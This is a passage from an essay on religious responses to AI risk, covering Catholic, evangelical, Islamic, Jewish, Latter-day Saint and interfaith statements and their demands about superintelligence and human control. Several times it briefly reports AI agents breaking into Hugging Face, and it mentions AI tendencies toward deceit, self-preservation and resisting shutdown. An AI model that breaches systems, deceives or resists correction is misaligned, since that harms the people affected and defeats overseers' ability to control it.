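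Cantú said bishops "don't know much" about technology but are learning quickly. They have three academic consultants, including the bioethicist Charles Camosy, whose main interest is keeping human beings at the centre of health care. The church can act in health care without waiting for Congress, because Catholic hospitals treat more than one in seven American patients each day. If those hospitals refused to buy a diagnostic system that no doctor could override, they would put commercial pressure on its maker.

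The bishops also changed their investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions use. The conference will not invest in companies that make AI technologies which "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person". Depending on how strictly its fund managers read that phrase, the rule might exclude most of the large technology companies or only the makers of an app that undresses people in photographs. It applies to companies that design, develop or manufacture AI, so it would seem to leave out an insurer that buys a biased system to reject claims. The bishops also say they will encourage companies to protect children online and to support workers who lose their jobs to automation. Investors usually have more influence over a company while they own its shares, so selling shares may weaken that effort.

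In September, two months before the Baltimore meeting, two Catholic specialists supported the AI executives' calls for a slowdown. Matthew Harvey Sanders told Christian that the warnings were "reasonable" and "overdue". His company makes Magisterium AI, which answers questions from official church documents, so he is unlikely to be hostile to the technology, though a slowdown among the largest developers might cost his small firm little. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center and belongs to a Vatican working group on AI, said that the people closest to AI know best what it can do and deserve to be heard.

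Green's argument is reasonable but incomplete. Insiders know more, but their shares, reputations and rivals also give them incentives. Olah had asked the church for critics whom those incentives could not influence, which is a reason to check the insiders' warnings with people who have nothing to gain. Neither Sanders nor Green speaks for the church, and they endorsed a broad idea, not a bill. They also disagreed with President Trump, who told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in".

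Below the level of the bishops, the teaching spreads mostly through study material. The human development department has produced a kit to help parishes and groups work through the encyclical, and Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'* offers it for download with summaries of the five chapters. In July 2026, the Irish parish of Rahan posted on its website the passage from Leo XIV about accepting human limits and building for the common good. A parishioner who read it would learn an attitude to technology but nothing about testing models or slowing their development. Many Catholics will never see even that much of the teaching, as happened with *Laudato Si'*.

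### Markets, and whether the encyclical asks for enough

The European Conservative's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026) observes that readers who expected a Vatican policy on AI received something much closer to religious instruction, which can be praise or criticism. A Catholic who believes AI could soon escape human control may well find the Vatican document's demands too weak, while one who trusts markets may find them too strong.

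Catholics who favour free markets can cite *Centesimus Annus* (1991), in which John Paul II called the free market the most efficient way to use resources and meet needs. They can also appeal to subsidiarity, since a national AI regulator is remote from families and local firms. Their best argument draws on Leo's own fear that control of AI will be concentrated in a few hands. Heavy regulation might make that concentration worse, because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance departments and small ones often can't.

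The objection is serious, but it doesn't refute the encyclical. The same passage of *Centesimus Annus* says that many human needs have no place on the market. Subsidiarity assigns a task to the lowest level that can do it, and no family or town can inspect a frontier AI model. As for concentration, the cost of chips and data centres had already limited the most advanced AI to a few companies when American rules were still light. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers from rules meant for large ones. The objection is a good reason to write regulation carefully. Leo leaves room for that because he doesn't prescribe a particular law.

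Those who find the encyclical too mild object to that restraint. "Disarm" sounds like a demand, but Leo doesn't list any systems that companies must not build, and he wants a slower pace only at times. The natural reply is that popes teach principles and leave laws to people who know the subject. Leo said at the launch that the church has no "technical answers". Any specific rule in an encyclical would also become outdated. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face after he published it in May.

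The church has been more specific about other dangers. Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as their use, and in 2017 the Vatican ratified the treaty that bans them. Francis also called for a ban on weapons that choose and kill their targets without human control. Leo took nuclear disarmament as his model, and one equivalent for AI could be a ban on building systems that nobody can reliably shut down. It would fit his principles, and he could support it without claiming technical expertise, just as Francis condemned nuclear weapons without being a weapons expert.

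## How evangelicals and other Protestants have responded

Protestants, who have no equivalent of the pope, have responded to AI through scattered statements, resolutions and open letters. Most are American and evangelical, and almost none are binding. The earliest set out principles, while later ones contain requests to the president and Congress. The most specific requests concern harms that are already visible, such as fake sexual images and chatbots that harm children.

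### From principles to a resolution

In April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy agency, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. According to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), specialists in business, public policy, technology, ethics and theology wrote it, and about 65 evangelical leaders initially signed it. They included J. D. Greear, then president of the convention, and the theologian Wayne Grudem, and all signed only on their own behalf.

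The statement has twelve articles, each setting out what the signatories affirm and what they deny. In Article 3 they affirm that AI can inform moral decisions, but deny that people can hand over their responsibility to "any form of AI that will ever be created". They say God will judge people for their own actions and for those of the tools they make. On this view, a judge who follows a program's advice on a prison sentence is still responsible for the sentence. In other articles, the signatories say they expect AI to be biased because people make it, so they want people to keep checking it. They also hold that a company may need more than a person's informed consent before it exploits that person's data.

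The articles on war and government come closest to the subject of control. The ERLC's wording requires "human oversight or review" for any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables. Because of the "or", an officer could comply by reviewing a strike after it had killed people. The signatories also say that nobody should ever delegate to AI the governing authority that God gave to human beings alone. This forbids appointing a machine as ruler but doesn't deal with a system that escapes its operators, because in that case nobody has delegated anything.

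Two sympathetic readers found the statement thin in places. David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, thought it stronger on theology than on the practical problems of new technology. Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who had reviewed a draft, called it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the work of developing AI. Parker had a point, since sin is probably the doctrine evangelicals could most easily apply to a race between AI companies. If people are prone to greed and pride, and the first company to succeed stands to make a fortune, outsiders have good reason not to take the companies' safety assurances on trust.

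In June 2023, Southern Baptist messengers adopted a resolution that Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* describes as probably the first on the ethics of AI from a major denomination. They called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI, and said that human dignity must be central to any regulation of it. They also asked people who use AI not to deceive others or take advantage of them for unjust gain or power. Like the Vatican, they based a person's worth on the image of God and not on ability or usefulness, so a worker who loses a job to software keeps the same dignity. They warned of what might happen if people used the technology without godly wisdom, which is a different concern from people being unable to stop it.

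The messengers couldn't direct the ERLC to act on the resolution, but the ERLC announced that the resolution would become the "cornerstone" of its advocacy on AI. A lobbyist can tell a senator that the largest Protestant denomination in the country has voted on the subject, but the resolution's wording is so broad that the lobbyist could use it to support or oppose almost any bill.

### The letter to President Trump

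The clearest evangelical warning about loss of control came in a letter to President Trump on 21 May 2025. Its lead signatories were Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez. Moore, who founded a public relations firm, had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at the 2017 inauguration, according to Perrigo's TIME article *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. About a dozen prominent evangelicals had signed by the day of release, according to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals dub Trump AI president, call for advisory council*, including Doug Clay, who leads the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. The letter stayed open for signature, and later signatories include a retired English vicar and a man who describes himself only as "Christian and father".

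Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) reproduces the full text of an appeal to Trump. The signatories want America to move fast on AI that serves medicine and other everyday needs, but oppose building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They ask Trump to set up an advisory council, or give the task to an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. People of faith, ethicists and others whose main concern isn't commercial would take part.

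The signatories also insist that America must win the AI race and say they do not want the AI revolution to slow down. America could win without building machines that nobody can control if winning means having the best medical and industrial tools. But if it means being first to build AI that outdoes human experts at everything, which is how Perrigo described Trump's approach, the country might have to build the machines they oppose. The signatories don't say which goal they would give up if the two conflict. It isn't clear that their council would help, because they don't ask for it to have the power to stop a company from training or releasing a system.

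The signatories may have accepted that ambiguity to get a hearing. They call Trump "the AI President" and say that Divine Providence put him in a position to guide AI. Several of his advisers dismissed the idea that AI might escape human control, so a letter demanding a halt would probably have achieved nothing. The Future of Life Institute, a secular organisation that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, hosts the letter and sent it to journalists. Its involvement may help explain why the sentence about control sounds so much like an AI safety researcher's. The signatories still endorsed that sentence, which is more direct than anything in most evangelical documents on AI.

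### What evangelicals have asked of Congress

A month later, the National Association of Evangelicals addressed specific legislation, the ten-year ban on state AI rules that Congress was considering as part of a large budget bill. *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the association joined other religious leaders in asking members of Congress to reject the ban, because both states and the federal government have a part in protecting citizens from abuse. The Senate voted 99–1 against the ban. Church lobbyists can't claim much of the credit, since many state officials from both parties had also objected.

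Before a House hearing on chatbots, the National Association of Evangelicals joined faith groups in asking lawmakers to make sure that algorithms direct people towards human contact and do not reinforce self-harm or addictive behaviour. It welcomed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images posted without a person's consent once someone reports them. In February 2026 it sent another letter, in support of survivors of AI exploitation. Of the association's efforts, its defence of state laws has the most bearing on loss of control over AI, because states that can regulate chatbots can also require safety tests of the most capable models.

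In October 2026 the association followed these letters with a formal policy statement on AI. The association's staff can argue from this statement in Washington, but the forty member denominations remain free to disagree with it.

The association's president, Walter Kim, had already explained his thinking in a Wall Street Journal article, which TaxProf Blog's *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* excerpts. "We must shape AI before it shapes us," he wrote. He argued that kings in the ancient Near East claimed to be the image of a god to justify their power, whereas Genesis gives that royal dignity to everyone, including slaves and women. Kim thinks that markets alone will not protect children, truth or human dignity, and that religious communities have thousands of years of experience with all of these, so he wants those communities to have a say in public policy. He also signed a multifaith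 statement in Rome in October 2025 that called for AI to stay under human control.

Kim describes regulation as "a guardrail, not a brake". But at the time of the Rome meeting, the National Association of Evangelicals quoted him as saying that the technology was advancing faster than ethical thinking about it. If so, one obvious remedy would be to slow the technology, but he would prefer that the ethics catch up. That may work for chatbots, where lawmakers can amend a bad rule, but it is much riskier for a system that people might not be able to correct after the first mistake.

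### Whether to believe the AI companies

By September 2026 the leaders of the AI companies were calling for AI development to slow down, and Christian media were reporting their warnings. *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (2026), from the Christian broadcaster CBN News, reported that the executives all agreed AI was developing dangerously fast, and that leaders in both parties had promised to look harder at its dangers.

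Many evangelicals distrust these executives. Russell Moore (2026), in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, argued that disliking them was no reason to ignore what they say. If the heads of the most influential companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control, he asked, why does no one care? Moore, who is not the Johnnie Moore of the letter to Trump, led the ERLC when it released the 2019 statement. He said then that issues surrounding technology and AI kept him awake at night more than any others.

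Moore has worried about more than loss of control. In 2024 he wrote in Christianity Today that Christians should "fear no evil" from chatbots but might not be ready for the future they would bring. TaxProf Blog's *AI, Your Brain, and Faith* (2026) records that in August 2026 he took up the columnist David Brooks's warning of a "cognitive underclass", people who let AI read, write and think for them until they can no longer do it themselves. A pastor could act on that warning by teaching people to read, but the September warning is harder for Christians to act on because a congregation has no direct way to make an AI company's systems controllable.

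Gavin Merrifield of Christians in Science suspects the executives' motives, but he told Evangelicals Now that people outside the companies had been calling for caution for many years. Someone who distrusts the executives can therefore find much the same warning from earlier critics who had no share price to protect.

Some of the conservative evangelicals Moore would need to persuade about AI discount what he writes, because he left the ERLC in 2021 and has criticised Donald Trump for years.

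### Reading AI through Revelation

Some pastors connect AI with Revelation, the last book of the New Testament. Its thirteenth chapter describes a beast with authority over every nation, an image of the beast that speaks, and a mark that people must have to buy or sell. Many American Baptists and Pentecostals read the book as a forecast. They expect the rapture, when Christ will take believers from the earth, and the tribulation, a period of terrible suffering. Other Protestants read it as a description of the pressures Christians face in every age, so they have less reason to look for a particular technology in it.

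Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who told his congregation that AI wants to be God, belongs to the first group. In Mint's *AI has a god problem*, he explains how useful AI surveillance would be in Revelation's last days. He said that what he sees coming "doesn't scare me", but it troubles him for people who aren't ready. Both reactions come from the same belief. Most of all, he wants those people to convert, which no law on AI could make them do.

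The same belief can lead people to do nothing about AI. If Revelation describes what must happen, a person may conclude that no government can prevent it. Hutchinson observed that when people hear predictions of doom, they decide that "the preacher must have been right". They then take an AI laboratory's warning as confirmation of the prophecy, not as a reason to write to Congress. Some researchers have looked for a similar effect on support for climate policy. Reading Revelation can even lead someone to oppose safeguards. The investor Peter Thiel, for example, has lectured on an Antichrist who gains power by promising safety from technology.

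None of these conclusions follows from the belief alone. In Matthew's gospel Jesus says that nobody knows the day or hour of the end, so a Christian who is certain that it will come still can't be certain that AI will bring it. A disaster might kill millions, and history might continue for another thousand years. The 2019 statement says its signatories do not fear the future because nothing people create can thwart God's plan or replace humanity as the bearer of his image. Christians believed this during plagues and world wars and still tried to cure the sick and end the fighting.

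Hutchinson opposes slowing AI because he does not want China to get ahead. He would have little reason to worry about that if he thought human decisions made no difference before the end, so he himself is not a fatalist about policy. Showing him how China could be held to the same terms would be more likely to win his support for a slowdown than arguing with him about the rapture.

### AI as a tool for mission

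Other church leaders are using AI. Roy Moran, a church planter in Kansas City, works with a movement that teaches Christians to lead Bible studies for people outside the faith. In The Lion's *The dangers are not innate to AI itself*, he says translation teams use AI to clean up recordings of Scripture in languages with few resources, so that communities can hear the Bible on audio devices. He calls AI "just a tool" and sees the danger in using it passively or without discernment.

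Pope Leo rejects the idea that technology is neutral until someone uses it. The idea fits Moran's recordings well enough, since software that removes background noise has no aims of its own, but it fits less well for AI agents that choose their own steps towards a goal. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the people who started them had not chosen that target.

Adolphus Lacey, pastor of a Black Baptist church in Brooklyn, wants churches involved for another reason. In *The Black Church Writes AI's Next Chapter*, Lacey (2026) argues that great technological changes often leave poorer communities behind, and he urges pastors to take free AI training and meet the people who build the systems. He writes his sermons by hand, then asks ChatGPT where a newcomer to the faith might get lost. Lacey sees exclusion as the chief risk, and slowing AI development would not by itself give his congregation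 a say. He appears in a report on faith and AI that seems to be from OpenAI, so he isn't a detached observer, though his argument doesn't depend on the company.

Most Protestant pastors seem to want AI to help them study Scripture without deciding what it means. The Pathway's *Most pastors wary of AI interpreting Scripture, but still use technology* (2026) reports that 94% of pastors in Barna's survey were concerned about how AI interprets Scripture, yet only 5% rejected it as a tool for difficult passages. Sixty per cent wanted it to explain the main interpretations without choosing between them. Daniel Copeland of Barna worried that thousands of pastors who rely on the same few tools would begin to give the same quick answers.

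Brad Hill of Gloo, Barna's partner in the survey, advised pastors to choose tools "aligned to God's word". He meant tools whose answers fit Christian teaching, which Gloo also wants to supply. AI safety researchers use "alignment" more broadly. A chatbot could give orthodox answers about the Trinity and still resist being switched off if it were part of a more capable system.

### Mainline churches and British evangelicals

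Mainline Protestants, who belong to the older and generally more liberal American denominations, began working on common positions later. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit on AI in August 2026, and the National Council of Churches plans to return to the subject at a meeting in early 2027. According to Episcopal News Service, that meeting should produce joint "guidance and guardrails", which could mean anything from a study booklet to support for a bill.

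Mainline writers seem likely to begin with justice for workers and care for the environment. *The price of AI's techno-religious promises*, a column in The Christian Century, a leading mainline magazine, presents both as sacrifices the AI industry is asking the public to make. Those concerns could lead a church to oppose a data centre or support a union, whatever it believes about superintelligence.

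British evangelicals have had a more specific proposal to consider. In 2026, seventy MPs and peers from several parties asked the prime minister to adopt an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and seek an international ban on developing superintelligence. Evangelicals Now interviewed Christian scientists and ministers in September, who disagreed about the danger but agreed that simply rejecting AI was not the answer.

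Some of their reassurance is weak. The biophysicist David Watts argued that superintelligence could replace humanity only by using robots, that robots need electricity, and that rival superintelligent factions would probably destroy one another. But a war between those factions could also harm the people living through it. AI could also do great harm without robots, since hospitals, banks and water companies depend on computers.

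David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, was more cautious. He saw hype both in companies that promise utopia and in politicians who fear Armageddon, and he recalled the Tower of Babel as an early case of people using technology to find fame and security apart from God. His advice to "tread carefully" could support either a slowdown or voluntary restraint, and he did not choose between them.

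### What a resolution changes in a congregation

The Southern Baptists voted on a resolution about AI in 2023, at a meeting where most of the attention went to whether women may be pastors. Collin Hansen of The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, recalls that he and his colleagues wanted to make AI a major focus that year. They "couldn't get anybody interested" in 2023 or 2024, and found only a little more interest in the two years after. The resolution evidently did not get people interested in AI, even those who follow evangelical debates.

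Lifeway's September 2025 survey suggests why AI so often goes undiscussed in church. Christianity Daily reports that 20% of Protestant pastors were ignoring AI and another 18% were avoiding it. A pastor who avoids using AI may still preach against it, but one who ignores it is unlikely to read a resolution about it aloud. Churchgoers were almost evenly split on whether they would value a sermon applying biblical principles to AI, with 42% in favour and 43% against. About half of those under 50 thought such a sermon worthwhile, compared with a third of those aged 65 and over.

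A resolution is most useful to a pastor who already wants to speak about AI. He can use it to show doubtful members that other Baptists share his concern, and he can borrow wording they have approved. It can also help a church member who wants to start a study group or question the church's use of a chatbot. But a Southern Baptist pastor who would rather avoid the subject is free to do so, and if his congregation is mostly over 65, few members are likely to complain.

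## Jewish, Muslim and Latter-day Saint responses, and joint statements across faiths

Muslims, Jews and Latter-day Saints draw their reasons for caution about AI from different scriptures and legal traditions. The statements their leaders sign with other faiths include little of this reasoning and mostly list general principles. In October 2025, though, one group of Jewish and Christian leaders also demanded that nobody develop superintelligence until it is safe.

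### Trust and harm in Islam

In the Qur'an (2:30), God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa*, a deputy or successor, on earth. The angels ask why he would choose a creature that will spread corruption and shed blood. In a later chapter (33:72), God offers a trust, *amana*, to the heavens, the earth and the mountains. They refuse it out of fear, and humanity accepts it. Many Muslims conclude from these verses that people look after the earth on God's behalf and will answer to him for it, an idea similar to Christian stewardship.

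*Answering Divine Love*, a paper on Islam and superintelligence, finds a weakness in this idea. Pre-modern Sunni commentators held that humans are set apart partly by their role as stewards, but a machine that exceeded people in intelligence and power could take that role from them. The paper instead draws on the medieval mystic Ibn al-ʿArabī to argue that humans are distinctive because they can respond to God's love. No machine could threaten human worth on this view, but the view gives nobody a reason to stop building one. The idea of a trust does, because a deputy who hands his duties to something he can't correct has failed whoever appointed him.

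Jurists also weigh public benefit (*maslaha*) against harm, and a widely used maxim puts preventing harm first. They consider how likely the harm is. In two classic examples, a farmer may grow grapes even though someone might make wine from them, but nobody may dig a well in a public road, because people will probably fall in. Two jurists who accept the maxim could still disagree about advanced AI if they disagree about how likely it is to cause harm.

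The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which belongs to an intergovernmental organisation of mostly Muslim states, ruled on AI at a session in Doha in May 2025. (*Fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence.) The jurists had 33 research papers to review, according to ICESCO (2025), the Islamic world's educational and scientific organisation. In the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they held that developing and using AI is permissible by default, under six conditions:

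- its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful;
- it must bring benefit and prevent harm;
- it must not insult beliefs or religious symbols;
- it must protect information, rights and freedoms;
- it must not threaten individual, social or national security;
- people must use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

A system that nobody could correct would probably fail the second and fifth conditions, however good its makers' intentions. But the jurists didn't say who should check a system against the conditions, or whether that should happen before a company builds it. They recommended studying whether AI could have legal personality, which matters because a company might try to shift blame for harm onto a system that the law treated as a person.

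In March 2025, 53 countries approved a separate text, ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2024). SDAIA is the Saudi state's data and AI authority, so the charter is partly a government's account of how to govern its own work. Muslims in North America may be more likely to read *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), which uses jurisprudence to guide both how people develop AI and how they use it.

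### The golem and the parapet in Judaism

A golem is an artificial man whom a rabbi brings to life with sacred words. Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century rabbi, recorded a story about his ancestor Elijah of Chelm, whose golem kept growing until Elijah feared it would destroy the world. He tore the name of God from its forehead, and the golem scratched his face as it turned back to dust. In the better-known Prague legend, Rabbi Judah Loew makes a golem to protect the city's Jews and has to disable it when it runs wild.

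Gershom Scholem, the leading historian of Jewish mysticism, applied the legend to computers in 1965, when the Weizmann Institute in Israel named a new machine Golem at his suggestion. He ended his speech by telling the golem and its creator to develop peacefully and not destroy the world. Scholem was half joking, but Emden's story contains much of the modern argument about loss of control. The golem is useful at first and has no wicked plan, but it becomes dangerous as it grows stronger. The stories offer more hope than many AI safety researchers do, because the rabbi can still stop the golem by reaching its forehead.

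Jewish law requires owners to deal with a danger before anyone is hurt. Deuteronomy 22:8 requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof so that nobody falls off, and the Talmud applies the verse to keeping a vicious dog or an unsteady ladder at home. Exodus 21 adds that the owner of an ox is far more guilty of a death if the ox has gored before and he ignored the warnings. OpenAI would be in a similar position if its agents broke into another company's computers after the Hugging Face attack. The parapet law lets people have roofs if they make them safe, so it supports safety requirements for AI more readily than a ban. It would support a ban only if nobody knew how to build the safeguards.

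Rabbis have also spoken about AI at interfaith meetings, usually in broader terms. Daniel Feldman of Yeshiva University hoped that AI developers would take account of "the religious concerns of so much of humanity", according to *With a Moral Compass AI Could Offer the Gift of Possibility* (The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, 2026).

### Latter-day Saints and moral agency

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has a central leadership that can speak for the whole church, unlike Judaism and Sunni Islam. In 2024 it published principles to guide its own use of AI under four headings: spiritual connection, transparency, privacy and security, and accountability. The principles include no demands on AI companies.

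Gerrit Gong, one of the church's twelve apostles, discussed AI in a speech in Athens, *Faith, Moral Compass, and the Gift of Possibility* (Gong, 2026). Latter-day Saints believe that God sent people to earth to choose between good and evil for themselves, and Gong wants AI to protect this "human moral agency". He argues that AI is concentrating information, technology and money, and that the resulting power threatens freedom. He would not leave AI's moral direction to companies seeking profit or governments with political motives.

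Gong also names dangers that AI safety researchers study. He wants developers to reduce AI's tendencies towards deceit, self-preservation and a "will to power", and says these are more serious because nobody really knows how the systems work. He warns against giving an AI a single overriding goal, such as making paper clips, an example safety researchers use to show how a harmless aim could end in disaster. He also asks developers to "preserve human ability to pause", by which he seems to mean people's habit of thinking before they act, rather than an off switch. His example is Ken Jennings, the quiz champion who lost to IBM's computer Watson and said that one difference between them was that he could hesitate.

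His main practical project is a test of how AI models portray religion. Researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities are checking whether the models describe believers accurately, honestly and respectfully, and plan to publish rankings. Gong cites a review of 12,000 papers on bias in language models, of which fewer than 0.2% dealt mainly with religion. He also says that in early tests a newer model sometimes showed more bias than its predecessor, so companies can't assume the problem will disappear as models improve. The test could help people whose faith a chatbot misrepresents, but it would not measure whether developers can control their models.

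### Buddhist and Sikh contributions

In October 2025 the Dalai Lama hosted more than 120 academics, scientists and policymakers for a dialogue on minds, AI and ethics. Public Square Magazine's *The Soul Beyond the Algorithm* reports that he wanted to bring the contemplative study of the mind into work on AI, and to explore how science and compassion could serve humanity. Buddhist writers often ask whether a use of AI reduces suffering. That standard could apply to both a chatbot that harms a lonely teenager and an autonomous weapon.

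Sikhs have no official position on AI, but the scholar Jasjit Singh says their scripture stresses a person's intention in using a tool and whether the tool leads towards the oneness of humanity. This helps someone decide how to use a chatbot, but it is less useful for AI agents, which may not do what their users intend.

### How the Joint Statement came about

The simplest way to get several faiths to agree is to ask them to sign an existing text. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Vatican's Rome Call in January 2023, according to FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023). Leaders of Buddhist, Hindu and other faiths followed in July 2024 at a meeting in Hiroshima that included eleven religions, according to the Holy See Press Office (2024). Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* notes that participants talked more about how AI might serve ethics and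 peace than about any apocalyptic threat from it.

About 40 religious leaders, academics and AI experts met in Rome for two days and issued a new text, the Joint Statement on Ethics and Artificial Intelligence, on 22 October 2025 (Deseret News, 2025). The American Security Foundation, whose donors include atheists, sponsored the summit. It also organised the statement, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead* (2025). Forty people could hardly have written ten pages in two days, so much of the statement was probably drafted beforehand. Participants could not attribute remarks to one another without permission, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn what the group rejected.

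The signatories agreed on five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good. They also asked for independent evaluation of AI systems and protection for children, and said that people must never worship AI. They based human dignity on the belief that everyone is made in the Creator's image, which Jews and Christians share. Buddhists, who do not believe in a creator, would have trouble signing a statement based on that belief. The signatories call themselves Jewish and Christian leaders, although they write of a duty that falls on more than six billion people of faith.

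Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes a much firmer passage, in which the signatories draw a "collective moral red line" against superintelligence. They include Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals; Johnnie Moore, who led the evangelical letter to President Trump; Rabbi David Bashevkin; and Ryan Anderson, who heads the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center.

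### Comparing it with the Statement on Superintelligence

On the same day, the Future of Life Institute released a second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement is a single sentence with a short introduction and has drawn more than 70,000 signatures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Kim and Johnnie Moore among the signatories, along with the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

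| Clause | Joint Statement | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can outperform all humans at most mental tasks | AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks |
| What should happen | "we must not develop" it | "a prohibition" on developing it |
| Safety condition | "until we agree it is safe, controllable" | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" |
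| Public condition | "desired by the broader public" | "strong public buy-in" |
| Demands about other AI | Five principles, independent evaluation, protection for children | None |

Both texts would stop superintelligence until it meets nearly the same conditions. They differ mainly in who would enforce the halt and who would judge safety. A company could respect the Joint Statement's moral red line voluntarily, but the second text's prohibition needs a government to enforce it. The Joint Statement leaves the judgement of safety to an undefined "we", while the second text leaves it to scientists. Neither says how to measure scientific consensus or public support.

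The similar wording is unlikely to be a coincidence. *Fraternity in the age of AI*, an earlier appeal to Pope Leo from a roundtable of experts of various faiths, already contains the phrase about "broad scientific consensus", followed by a demand for "clear and broad public consent". Another copy, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), is dated 12 September. The appeal also calls for a binding treaty and an oversight body with enforcement powers, which neither October statement repeats in its lines on superintelligence.

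Kim and Moore went further in October than they had before. Kim had wanted guardrails instead of brakes, but prohibiting the development of superintelligence puts a brake on at least one kind of AI. Moore's letter in May had asked Trump only for an advisory council. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the October statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because developers could proceed once they had adequate safety measures. That may reassure conservatives who dislike bans, but the prohibition would be permanent if nobody found a way to control superintelligence.

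### Whether broad agreement has to be vague

Statements that more people have to agree on are likely to contain weaker demands. In 2023, thirty British faith and belief leaders wrote to the science minister after meeting at an event hosted by Google. Christian Today's *Christians join faith leaders in raising ethical concerns about artificial intelligence* reports that they called for accountability, ethical guidelines and better public understanding of AI, all of which Google could easily support. The Joint Statement's five principles are similarly weak. Most AI companies already say they value accuracy, privacy and security, and the principles don't specify how accurate a model must be before release.

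The red line is a strong counterexample, since it conflicts with what the leading companies say they are trying to build. But it has had less attention than the principles. Deseret News's report on the signing and the National Association of Evangelicals' two accounts of the Rome and Athens summits all list the five principles but omit the red line, so a pastor who relied on these accounts would not know that Kim had signed a demand to hold back superintelligence.

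Defenders of general principles say people need common terms before they can agree on a law. Kim made this argument at the follow-up summit in Athens in May 2026, where participants reaffirmed the Joint Statement. He told the National Association of Evangelicals that the statement had given them "a shared moral vocabulary for the AI age". The summit's main new project, Moral Compass, will bring religious and technical people together, train faith leaders and develop ways to assess AI systems. Faith leaders who understand the technology should be able to make better demands later, but the project doesn't include a call for any particular law.

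*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, another Future of Life Institute project, is better evidence for Kim's argument. It includes a duty of care, disclosure of conflicts of interest and informed consent, which a legislator could write into a bill because doctors and lawyers already have similar obligations. The Congress of Christian Leaders, which Moore heads, and the Institute for Family Studies endorsed it. But trade unions, which took no part in the Rome talks, endorsed it too, so the more specific demands may come as much from the Future of Life Institute's organising as from any shared religious vocabulary.

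### Effects on laws and companies

Neither October statement appears to have changed a law so far. The Trump administration opposed the idea from the start. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, reported in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* that one White House official had recently dismissed existential risk and another had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". In July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published their own appeal. They warned that they could be close to automating AI research, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. What they saw in their own laboratories therefore probably influenced them more than the October statements did.

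Religious leaders have had some influence on company practice by talking to companies directly. The Free Press Journal reports that religious and ethics leaders helped Anthropic write the "constitution" that describes how its chatbot Claude should behave. That work has no connection to either October statement, and it concerns Claude's character, not whether Anthropic should build a more powerful system.

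The four universities' rankings may change company behaviour sooner. Tyler Deaton, who founded the American Security Foundation, hopes believers will use their "consumer power" to pressure AI companies. Before the universities had built the test, he predicted in Rome that many models would get an F. A company embarrassed by a bad grade could improve how its chatbot talks about religion without giving up its plans for superintelligence.

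## Religious arguments for and against caution over AI

Christians who want caution over AI usually argue from stewardship, the image of God, the sin of idolatry or the duty to protect the weak. Each argument applies to some harms better than others. Believers also have religious reasons to oppose caution, including simple trust in God and the arguments in Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist.

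### Stewardship

Stewardship is the belief that people hold the created world in trust from God and must answer for its care. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. People hold creation in trust from God.
2. A trustee may not stake the whole trust on a gamble.
3. Building advanced AI may be such a gamble.
4. So developers must hold advanced AI back until someone has shown that it is safe.

Some Christians put more weight on dominion, the authority over other creatures that God gives humanity in Genesis 1. In WORLD's *A reflexive fear of AI doesn’t serve Christ*, Isaac Willour argues that Christians exercise dominion when they use AI to translate the Bible or to catch people who prey on children. He doesn't deny that they answer to God for how they use it. Dominion may even be the better reason to oppose an uncontrollable AI, because people who build a machine they can't correct are giving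 away the authority God gave to human beings.

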